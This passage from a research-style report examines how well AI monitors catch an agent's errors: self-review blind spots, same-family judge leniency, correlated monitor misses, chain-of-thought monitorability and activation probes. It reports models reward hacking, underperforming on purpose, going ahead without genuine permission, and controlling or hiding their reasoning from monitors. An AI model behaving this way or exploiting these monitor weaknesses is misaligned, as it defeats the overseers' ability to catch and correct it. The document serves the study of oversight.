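A monitor may be asked to find an error rather than give a rating, and here too the place of the error matters. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The "self-correction blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

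A model that corrects 80% of mistakes when they are the user's, but only 28% when they are its own, has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in its correction rate. The average blind spot across 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, since they corrected the same ones when the user made them.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example answers, the median answer contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", because people who write or choose examples prefer polished ones. In two collections generated by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 correction words. Training one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Just adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average across models by 89.3%. Reasoning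 models already had little or no blind spot.

Part of the mechanism is visible in the models' internal states. In two small models, Tsui measured how these states differed between an error in the user's message and the same error in the model's reply. Shifting the states towards those for the user's error made the models correct more of their own errors. Self-attribution bias might have a similar cause, but it persisted in reasoning models, so the two cannot be exactly the same fault.

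In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model explicitly says that a claim is wrong, which is closer to a monitor's job. They planted false steps such as "5 × 16 = 96" in a model's reasoning and asked it to audit its work. Then they repeated the claim, character for character, in a user's message, a tool's output or a memory note, and asked again. Explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the rise was significant in ten of 12 combinations of model and task. Llama 3.3 70B flagged none of the false calculations in its own reasoning, but 87% of them in a memory note.

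Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the gain did not come just from drawing attention to the claim. General warnings did no better. Qwen2.5 72B flagged 3% of the false sums when told that its previous thoughts might contain errors, 17% when simply asked to audit its reasoning, and 70% when the claim appeared in a memory note.

However, final answers hardly changed, because the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong step. That may be good enough for a user who wants a sum done, but it is a failure in a monitor, which must flag the error so that others can act on it. Chen and colleagues ran only 30 tasks per combination. They also chose tasks on which the model had already failed to correct itself unprompted, so the numbers are higher than one should expect in ordinary use.

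Models can also be too harsh on their own work. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that models reviewing their own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, partly because they rejected answers so readily, including 35% of those that were already right. They made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. The damage was small only because the answering model ignored 15 of its reviewer's 18 false rejections, whereas a monitor with a veto would have blocked all 18 correct answers.

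### Sibling models and reviewers from the same product

Many agents have a reviewer from the same company rather than a copy of themselves. On GitHub, the site where many programmers share code, this is now common. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that one AI product had written and at least one AI product had reviewed. In 208,145 of them, the same product did both. If such reviewers simply waved their own product's work through, they should have left fewer comments on it. Four products reviewed enough code of both kinds to compare:

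| Reviewer | Comments per pull request from other products | Comments per pull request from its own product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

Three of the four reviewers left 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's code. This is weak evidence against the crudest form of favouritism. The difference comes mostly from a minority of pull requests with very many comments, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb class the effects as small or negligible. The two groups also differ in size, programming language and project. More importantly, nobody knows how many defects the code contained, so a reviewer could write more comments and still miss more bugs. "Same product" also doesn't mean "same model", because one product may use several models and two products may share one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest planting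 known defects and comparing reviewers that run on the model that wrote the code, a related model or an unrelated one, which would be a much better test.

Experiments with known models give mixed results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked unlabelled answers to medical questions. On average, judges placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 places nearer the top than judges from other families did. That average includes judges ranking their own answers, so the leniency towards sibling models could be smaller. *GAUGE* (2026) had a Claude judge and a GPT judge score AI agents on a seven-point scale. The Claude judge scored Claude agents higher than the GPT judge did, and this gap was 0.75 points larger than the gap for other agents. With only two judges, part of that 0.75-point difference might come from the GPT judge.

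*GAUGE* treats the inflation as tolerable because the ranking of the agents barely changed. That is reasonable if the goal is to rank agents, but a monitor blocks or allows each action by comparing its score with a fixed threshold. Inflation of three quarters of a point can be enough for the monitor to allow an action it would otherwise have blocked.

Other studies found no consistent leaning of this kind. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) had judges mark whether models gave in to user pressure. After allowing for each judge's general strictness, a GPT judge was up to 4.3 percentage points more lenient with its own family, a Claude judge was up to 7.7 points harsher, and a Gemini judge was close to neutral. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared a sibling of its documentation agent with a panel of three unrelated judges. The sibling marked more of the agent's statements correct than the panel did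 (279 against 245), but also far more incorrect (164 against 57). *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family.

When judges are lenient towards models from their own family, familiarity seems to explain much of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges gave each word or word fragment in a same-family answer a typical probability of about 50%, against 25% in answers from other families. Controlling for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the higher marks, because something else could make a text both easier to predict and more highly rated.

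None of these judges had to decide whether a risky action should go ahead, so their results give little evidence of how a sibling would treat the deletion of the branches. A developer would have to test the particular pair of models to find out whether the sibling is lenient.

### What a new context cures and what it leaves

Having the model review the command in a new context reduces self-attribution bias the most, because the command no longer looks like something the reviewer did. Khullar and colleagues consider the failures they found relatively easy to avoid this way. Telling the reviewer who wrote the command has little effect, so the developer probably doesn't need to hide that the same model wrote it.

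The gain from a new context is harder to see when the errors are not the model's own. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code and text, planted 150 errors in them, then asked the same model to find the errors in either the original session or a fresh one. The fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of planted errors found. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to tell apart. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh one. The paper has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, and the first two scores are close only when one run, whose records Song could not verify, is excluded. But the result fits the earlier finding that models show little bias towards mistakes they did not make.

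A command or patch is as predictable to a fresh instance of the model as it was to the instance that wrote it, so any leniency that comes from predictable text will remain when the fresh instance reviews it.

A model that reviews its own work as if it were someone else's also still lacks the knowledge it lacked when it wrote it, and this is probably the larger problem. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as somebody else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, and may not have had the knowledge to catch the rest. In Song's experiment, the fresh session found only 27% of the planted errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later comparison, added a reviewer model from another company. One fresh review by the original model and one by the other model together found 56.7% of the errors, against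 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from its being different.

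## Independence: when the monitor and the system make the same mistakes

An agent told to clean up old branches treats a branch as old if nobody has changed it for 90 days. A fresh instance of the same model reviews the deletion, applies the same rule and approves it. Both are wrong, because this team leaves its release branches untouched for months. The reviewer would have approved the same command from anyone, because even in a new conversation it uses the same mistaken definition of "old".

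A monitor is independent of the system it watches if it is no likelier to miss an error because that system made it. The share of all actions that are wrong and get past the monitor is

P(system errs) × P(monitor misses, given that the system erred).

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, and its monitor misses 10% of errors collected from elsewhere. If the monitor's mistakes are independent of the agent's, uncaught errors make up 0.1% of actions. If the monitor instead misses 60% of this agent's errors, they make up 0.6%. Over 100,000 actions, that is 600 uncaught errors rather than 100. The agent's error rate and the monitor's test result are the same in both cases. Sharing weights, training data or context with the agent raises only the monitor's miss rate on that agent's errors.

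A developer who multiplies the agent's error rate by the monitor's tested miss rate assumes independence, perhaps without noticing. As with self-attribution bias, only a test on errors the agent really makes can show how often the monitor misses them. A high miss rate on those errors doesn't prove that the agent and the monitor share a flaw, because an able agent makes few easy mistakes, and the ones it does make may be hard for any monitor to spot.

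### Two monitors with the same miss rate

The same problem arises between two monitors. Let each miss a share p of harmful actions, and let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same actions. The share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

Suppose two monitors each miss a fraction p of harmful actions, and their misses have correlation r. Both then miss the same action with probability p² + rp(1 − p). The first term is the probability if the misses were independent. The second is their covariance, which is r times p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If p is 10%, both monitors miss 1% of harmful actions when r is 0 and 5.5% when r is 0.5. The second monitor therefore catches 90% of the actions the first one missed when r is 0, but only 45% when r is 0.5.

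Correlated errors increase joint misses by a larger factor when the monitors are more accurate. If each monitor misses 1% of cases, a correlation of 0.5 raises the rate at which both miss from 0.01% to about 0.5%, or about fifty times. If each misses 10%, the same correlation multiplies the joint miss rate by 5.5.

Small correlations are also hard to detect. On a set the size of Anthropic's 52 real harmful actions, two monitors that each miss 10% would both miss the same action about 0.5 times on average if their errors were independent, and about once if their errors had a correlation of 0.1. A single test can't tell these cases apart, even though the correlation almost doubles the number of joint misses. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly argues that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written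 versions of a program fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

People have good reason to hope that enough imperfect checks will add up to a reliable one. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, dealt with circuits made of simple logic gates that each sometimes give the wrong output. According to Leverentz and Thomas's summary in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics* (2018), a designer can push such a circuit's probability of error towards zero by adding enough redundancy.

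In the model Gács (1986) describes, each component fails with a constant probability, independently of the others. Under that assumption, redundancy greatly reduces errors. If three voters are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and with five voters it is wrong 0.9% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each voter's errors have a common cause, so that all the voters are wrong together in 5% of cases. Three voters then give the wrong answer about 5.8% of the time, and adding more voters cannot bring that below 5%. When the voters share an error, the vote is unanimous, so the result gives no sign that it is wrong.

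*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains why the assumption of independent failures suits hardware better than software. Identical parts wear out at different times, but every copy of a program has the same bugs. Engineers therefore tried having separate teams write their own versions of a program, a method called N-version programming. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control parts of its wings, and Swedish railways used two to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

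### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Programs written by separate teams fail independently only if the teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program, for an anti-missile system, had to read simulated radar points, check 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

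Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Each got a different set, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

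Shared schooling doesn't seem to explain the common faults, because in a preliminary analysis they all turned up in programs from both universities. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, contained several of them.

Some of the faults were easy mistakes to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact mathematics but can at the limited precision the program had to use. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

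The researchers tested one small program and warned that the result might not hold for others. They concluded that writing several versions may improve reliability less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. The result is worrying for monitors because the students worked alone, in two states, and still made many of the same mistakes.

### Some cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together even if nothing connects their authors. Call the share of all programmers whose program would fail on an input that input's difficulty. On any one input, two programmers picked at random fail independently. But the chance that both fail on an input picked at random is

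(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with a probability of 0.4, and under another with a probability of 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so independence would give two tails with a probability of 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36, or 0.26. Failures are independent only if practically every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

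The variance of difficulty plays the same role here as r·p(1 − p) did for two monitors. Suppose nine out of ten harmful actions are easy, and any monitor has a 2% chance of missing them, while the tenth is hard and any monitor has an 82% chance of missing it. Each monitor misses 10% of the actions overall, but two monitors both miss 6.8% of them, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. This correlation comes from the differences in difficulty between actions, so buying the second monitor from another company wouldn't remove it, even if the two monitors had no training data or context in common.

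Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture this, since the chance of failing together varies from input to input. The coefficient is enough to work out how often two monitors with known miss rates both fail, but not how often three or more all fail. In one of their examples, a single program fails on 0.02% of inputs, and the goal is a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes 17. On any input that more than half of programmers would get wrong, adding versions to the vote makes the wrong answer more likely.

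According to Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, designers who force versions to be different could in principle make them fail together less often than independent versions would. When two monitors are of different kinds, each action has a separate difficulty for each kind, and the covariance of the two difficulties replaces the variance in the formula. If the actions that are hard for one kind tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the rate of joint misses falls below the product of the two miss rates. How much a developer gains from a second language model therefore depends on whether the actions that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for the first.

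### Language models choose the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer. They then used a regression to estimate how much that rate rose with the features the two models shared.

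| Agreement when both models err | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Average over all pairs | 42% | 60% |
| Increase with the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase with the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no estimate |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

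Two models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share a developer or an architecture, but a monitor that shares neither with the agent still agrees with the agent's errors far more often than chance would predict. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. On Helm, the models' accuracy affects how often their errors agree much more than sharing a developer does.

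These figures are not miss rates, because they leave out how often both models err in the first place. They do supply part of one. A monitor that checks an answer by working out its own and comparing the two will miss an error only if it makes the same one:

P(miss, given that the system erred) = P(monitor also wrong, given that the system erred) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong).

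If the monitor also answers incorrectly on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the agent on 60% of those, it misses 30% of the agent's errors. If it instead chose its wrong answers at random from three wrong options, it would miss 17%.

Kim and colleagues showed the effect by having the most accurate model from each developer grade the other models, using its own answers as the answer key. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same developer, because they graded shared mistakes as correct. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves. A monitor that grades this way and is less accurate than the agent would raise false alarms on correct work it couldn't have done itself.

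Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that two accurate models will agree often just by being right. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

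They then had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions were right or wrong. This is close to what a monitor does. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Accuracy explained some of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for it. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

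Goel and colleagues also report that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy. One reason may be that developers train them on much of the same data. Another may be the one Eckhardt and Lee gave for programs. As models stop making easy mistakes, the mistakes that remain are on questions that are hard for all of them, where nearly all of them may choose the same wrong option. Some of the similarity may also be an artefact of errors in the answer key, because two models that give the right answer are then counted as making the same mistake.

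The models in both papers are now more than a year old, and answering multiple-choice exam questions is very different from deleting branches. If the trend also holds for agents' actions, a better agent will make fewer errors, but a second model will catch a smaller share of them.

### A judge of a different design

A monitor that works differently from the agent ought to make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this idea with models from September and October 2026. Language models now apply rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking a text, in benchmarks and to produce training rewards. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models that reason before giving a verdict with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. All five judged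 the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion that humans had already judged.

The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of texts marked mainly on a scale, and counted how often the language models gave the same wrong verdict. The baseline was how often each language model gave that wrong verdict on other texts with the same criterion and the same human mark, which accounts for a general tendency to mark too low. The language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's confident errors, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent, and 86.5% of the Decider's, compared with 47.9%.

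The overlap limits how much accuracy can improve when a cheap monitor is combined with an expensive one in a common way, where the cheap one decides the cases it is sure about and passes on the rest. The combination can beat the expensive monitor only on cases that the cheap one keeps and gets right but the expensive one would have got wrong. There were few such cases with Jev as the first judge and one of the three language models as the second. Even with the best possible threshold, chosen after the fact, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than that of the best single judge, though the arrangement usually saved money.

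These may not all have been errors. Among texts marked by several people, Jev made 72 confident errors, 62 of them on cases where the human raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions didn't mention, in which case all the models lacked the same information. The Decider's training data also included labels from a sibling of one of the language models, which could have made its errors similar to theirs.

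A monitor may fail to catch a system's error even when it gives a different wrong verdict. On one set, essays by language learners, the language models seemed independent of the Decider because they repeated its confident errors no more often than the baseline. But in the main test all 36 of their verdicts on those errors were wrong, and in 20 of them the language model had marked the essay even further below the human mark than the Decider had.

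### What diversity still buys

The best evidence on the other side comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and had each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

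So the agents' failures were not independent either, but taking a majority vote among groups of three programs still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Of all 17,296 possible groups, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

This improvement came from voting out rare errors, but a common error remained. One program failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of all the failures behind the average of 387, and two better programs can outvote it. Many of the other programs shared a fault. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. No group failed more than 419 times, but many failed about that often, probably because at least two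 of their members had this fault.

Changing the agent system made only a modest difference. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different systems. Ron and colleagues tested one specification and one program per combination, so these percentages could easily change with another task.

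Song's mixed pair of reviewers doesn't show how much diversity helps, because the second model may just have been the better reviewer. To measure what a second model adds, a developer has to count the errors it catches that the first one missed, because the models' overall scores don't include that number.

### Are people's errors more independent?

A person can be worse than a monitor at spotting errors in general and still be the better check on a particular agent. The monitor that misses 10% of errors from elsewhere but 60% of this agent's leaves uncaught errors in 0.6% of the agent's actions. A person who misses 40% of errors, whoever makes them, would leave them in 0.4%. Yet in a test on errors supplied from elsewhere, the monitor would miss only a quarter as many as the person.

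The calculation depends on people and models finding different actions hard to judge. One reason to expect this is that a programmer knows what they meant by "old branches", which no model's training data contains. But models learn from text that people wrote, including their misconceptions, and a vague instruction can mislead both people and models.

The usual experiments can't show whether people and models make the same mistakes, because they treat human judgements as the truth. Kim and colleagues did this in a third test, which compared models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings, and Rao and Callison-Burch did it throughout. If a model misjudges a text in the same way people do, these experiments count its answer as correct. Measuring the overlap requires a standard that doesn't depend on human or model judgement, such as how a program behaves on tests.

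These studies do show that models resemble each other more than they resemble people. On all seven of the sets marked mainly on a scale, Rao and Callison-Burch found that their judges agreed more with one another than with the human marks. On marks for the helpfulness of AI assistants' replies, Jev and the three language models had an agreement of 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human marks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On five of the six sets with several human raters, the judges also agreed with one another more than a human rater agreed with the average of the other raters. Kim and colleagues cite a similar finding by Wenger and Kenett (2025), that models' answers on creative tasks are much more alike than people's are.

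This suggests, though only indirectly, that a person's errors overlap less with a model's errors than another model's do. People may differ from models because they notice different things or because they are inconsistent. An inconsistent overseer's misses would be fairly independent of the agent's errors, but there might be a lot of them.

The two missile-program experiments come closest to a comparison with an outside standard of truth, and give some reason for caution. In the 1980s, students wrote angle comparisons that were right in exact mathematics but wrong at limited precision. In 2026, some programs written by a Gemini model had the same kind of fault. Ron and colleagues attribute the Gemini fault to an ambiguity in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought none of the students' common faults came from the specification. In both experiments, shared faults were concentrated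 in a few awkward parts of the geometry. The difficulty Eckhardt and Lee described seems to affect both people and models, but measuring the overlap would require running the students' and agents' programs on the same inputs.

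## Access: what a monitor can see from inside the system

Suppose that before deleting the branches, the agent lists the latest change on each one. In its chain of thought, it notes that a colleague changed one of them that morning, then reasons that the user asked for a clean-up and probably won't mind. It issues the same command it would have issued without that recent change, so a monitor that sees only the command may find nothing wrong. A monitor that also reads the chain of thought sees that the agent had noted the colleague's work and went ahead anyway.

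The main advantage of a monitor inside the system is greater access to the agent. An outsider may be stricter and make different mistakes, but it usually has to judge the agent by its actions. An internal monitor may also be able to read the agent's reasoning, measure its internal states, or use its self-reports.

### Judging an agent that knows more than its overseer

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, named the underlying difficulty the informed oversight problem. When an overseer scores an agent's proposed action, the agent may know something about the consequences that the overseer doesn't. The overseer may then give a high score to an action that the agent could tell is bad. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent defends a computer system from attackers, and its owner rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. The agent does equally well by stopping attacks and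 by letting through the ones the owner won't notice. Seeing all the same data as the agent doesn't solve this if the owner can't understand what the agent understands. The owner needs to know the relevant facts that the agent knows, but not everything about how the agent works.

The wiki article *Informed oversight* discusses the obvious remedy of showing the overseer the agent's thought processes along with the action. An overseer that can use all the agent's information can estimate the action's value as well as the agent can. But to use that information, the overseer has to understand something about how the agent's mind is built, and much of a language model's mind is lists of numbers.

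A developer could train a "reporter" to read those numbers and answer questions in plain language. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano and colleagues, Alignment Research Center, 2021) explains why this might fail. People have to supply the right answers for training, so they use questions they can answer themselves. A reporter could do well on those questions either by translating what the model knows or by predicting what a person would believe after seeing the evidence. The two methods give different answers only where people are mistaken, and there the training data rewards predicting the person's belief. If people label 1,000 answers and get 20 wrong, a truthful reporter scores 98%, while one that imitates people can score 100%. Asked whether the branches are abandoned, the imitating reporter will answer yes whenever a person looking at the same screen would think so.

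johnswentworth (2022), in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, and his commenters argued about how much this matters. One of them, Buck, suggested asking an AI whether people would be happy with the outcome of the action it had just proposed. johnswentworth replied that a model trained to predict text would work out what text usually follows such a question, without consulting its own picture of the world. Someone inspecting its internal states could correctly find no attempt to deceive and then wrongly trust the answer. He also thought that people overseeing something smarter than themselves would often not know what to ask. Buck thought that a model which was dangerous but still did well on the tasks people trained it on would have to be thinking about deception, which would at least give a monitor something to find.

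Another commenter, leogao, distinguished between an AI that intends harm and hides it, one that foresees the harm as a side effect and does not care, and one that fails to foresee it. The discussion was about far more powerful systems and human extinction, but the distinction also applies to the branches. If the agent saw that morning's change and ignored it, a monitor with access to the agent's knowledge can catch the problem. If the agent never checked, it has no knowledge of the change, so the monitor has to look at the repository.

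### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is the easiest inside information to use because it is already in words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why it may be more revealing than the final answer. Training rewards outputs that don't display an intent to misbehave, but that intent may still appear in the reasoning if nobody rewards or penalises the reasoning directly. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI tested this idea while training what was then its most advanced model. GPT-4o, a weaker model, read that model's reasoning and looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It did much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

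Seeing an agent's reasoning helps a monitor most when an innocent action and a guilty one look the same. An agent that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability or may be failing on purpose, and its answers alone won't show which. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes another example, from the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, often asked the user for permission, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A monitor that couldn't see the reasoning could have taken this for a misunderstanding.

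OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. To measure it, OpenAI has an agent do a task and then asks a second model a question about what the agent did. In some tests, for example, the researchers slip a hint into the task and ask whether it influenced the answer. The second model sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI scores it with a measure called g-mean², which in terms of miss and false-alarm rates is

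(1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A monitor that flags everything misses nothing but scores 0. One that misses 20% of cases and falsely flags 10% scores 0.72.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At most reasoning lengths, a monitor that read only the chain of thought and one that saw everything both did worse on Astra. A monitor that saw only the actions did better, though OpenAI doesn't regard all of that gain as a real improvement.

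Much of the loss came from Astra's chains of thought being shorter, more often empty, and more likely to leave out what the monitor needed. When Astra reasoned at greater length, the gap mostly closed, except in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In those tests, a change the researchers had made to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave a justification in its reasoning that seemed unrelated to the change. A monitor that reads such reasoning may not learn why the model answered as it did.

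Two other measurements suggest that the problem may grow. One is how well a model can follow a user's instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can do this might also be able to keep something out of its reasoning. The other is how much a model can do without writing any reasoning. The UK institute expressed this as a time horizon, based on the difficulty of the mathematics problems that a model solves half the time.

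| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Control of reasoning, OpenAI's test (chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control of reasoning, UK institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The institute warned that the last figure for Astra may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data, and it made no claim about whether Astra would evade a monitor in practice. OpenAI did test this by instructing Astra to hide forbidden work. Monitors that saw only the reasoning often missed it. A specialised monitor that also saw the actions caught nearly all the sabotage, but OpenAI's general monitor caught little of the deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text. If it can't,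 the tasks most at risk are those it can do without much written reasoning, which surely include the branch deletion.

Earlier findings had been fairly hopeful. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' difficulty in controlling their reasoning as a reassuring limitation. Six months later, Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, reports that models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better or have certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase models' control over their reasoning. The study concludes that more intelligent models will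 be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though it calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. According to Inc. Russia's account of the study, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests.

A developer can recover some of the loss. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model then costs more to run, and OpenAI calls the extra cost a "monitorability tax". Asking the agent follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also helped. It is unclear whether companies will accept the extra cost if their competitors don't.

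### Measuring internal states

An activation probe doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. At each token, a language model computes lists of numbers, its activations, which usually run to thousands of entries. To train a linear probe, a developer collects examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, runs them through the model and records one of these lists, h, for each. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds a list of weights w and a constant b such that

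score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the harmful examples and close to 0 for the harmless ones. The term w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, which is why the probe is called linear. The model itself doesn't change.

Probes need very little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed. For 8,000 activations, a probe needs 8,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 100 billion. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a system that combines probes on Claude's activations with separate classifiers and sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifiers that need more computation. It needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. Since most traffic is harmless, that is a rough upper limit on the false-alarm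 rate. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from the same month, reported that existing types of probe performed poorly when inputs were much longer than their training examples, so the researchers designed new types. Pairing probes with a language model gave the best balance of accuracy and computation, and Google has deployed such probes in Gemini.

Both companies built these probes mainly to catch users seeking dangerous help, so their results don't include a miss rate for an agent that deletes the wrong branch. OpenAI applies a similar technique to its own agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check the activations at every token the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the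 sequence of events. The whole system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which is fast enough to stop a long intrusion but too slow to prevent the branches from being deleted.

A probe can also learn the wrong thing. If people labelled its training examples, it may have learned to detect what people think is harmful rather than what is harmful, which is the same problem the reporter has. And a probe gives a score for only one question, which somebody had to think of in advance.

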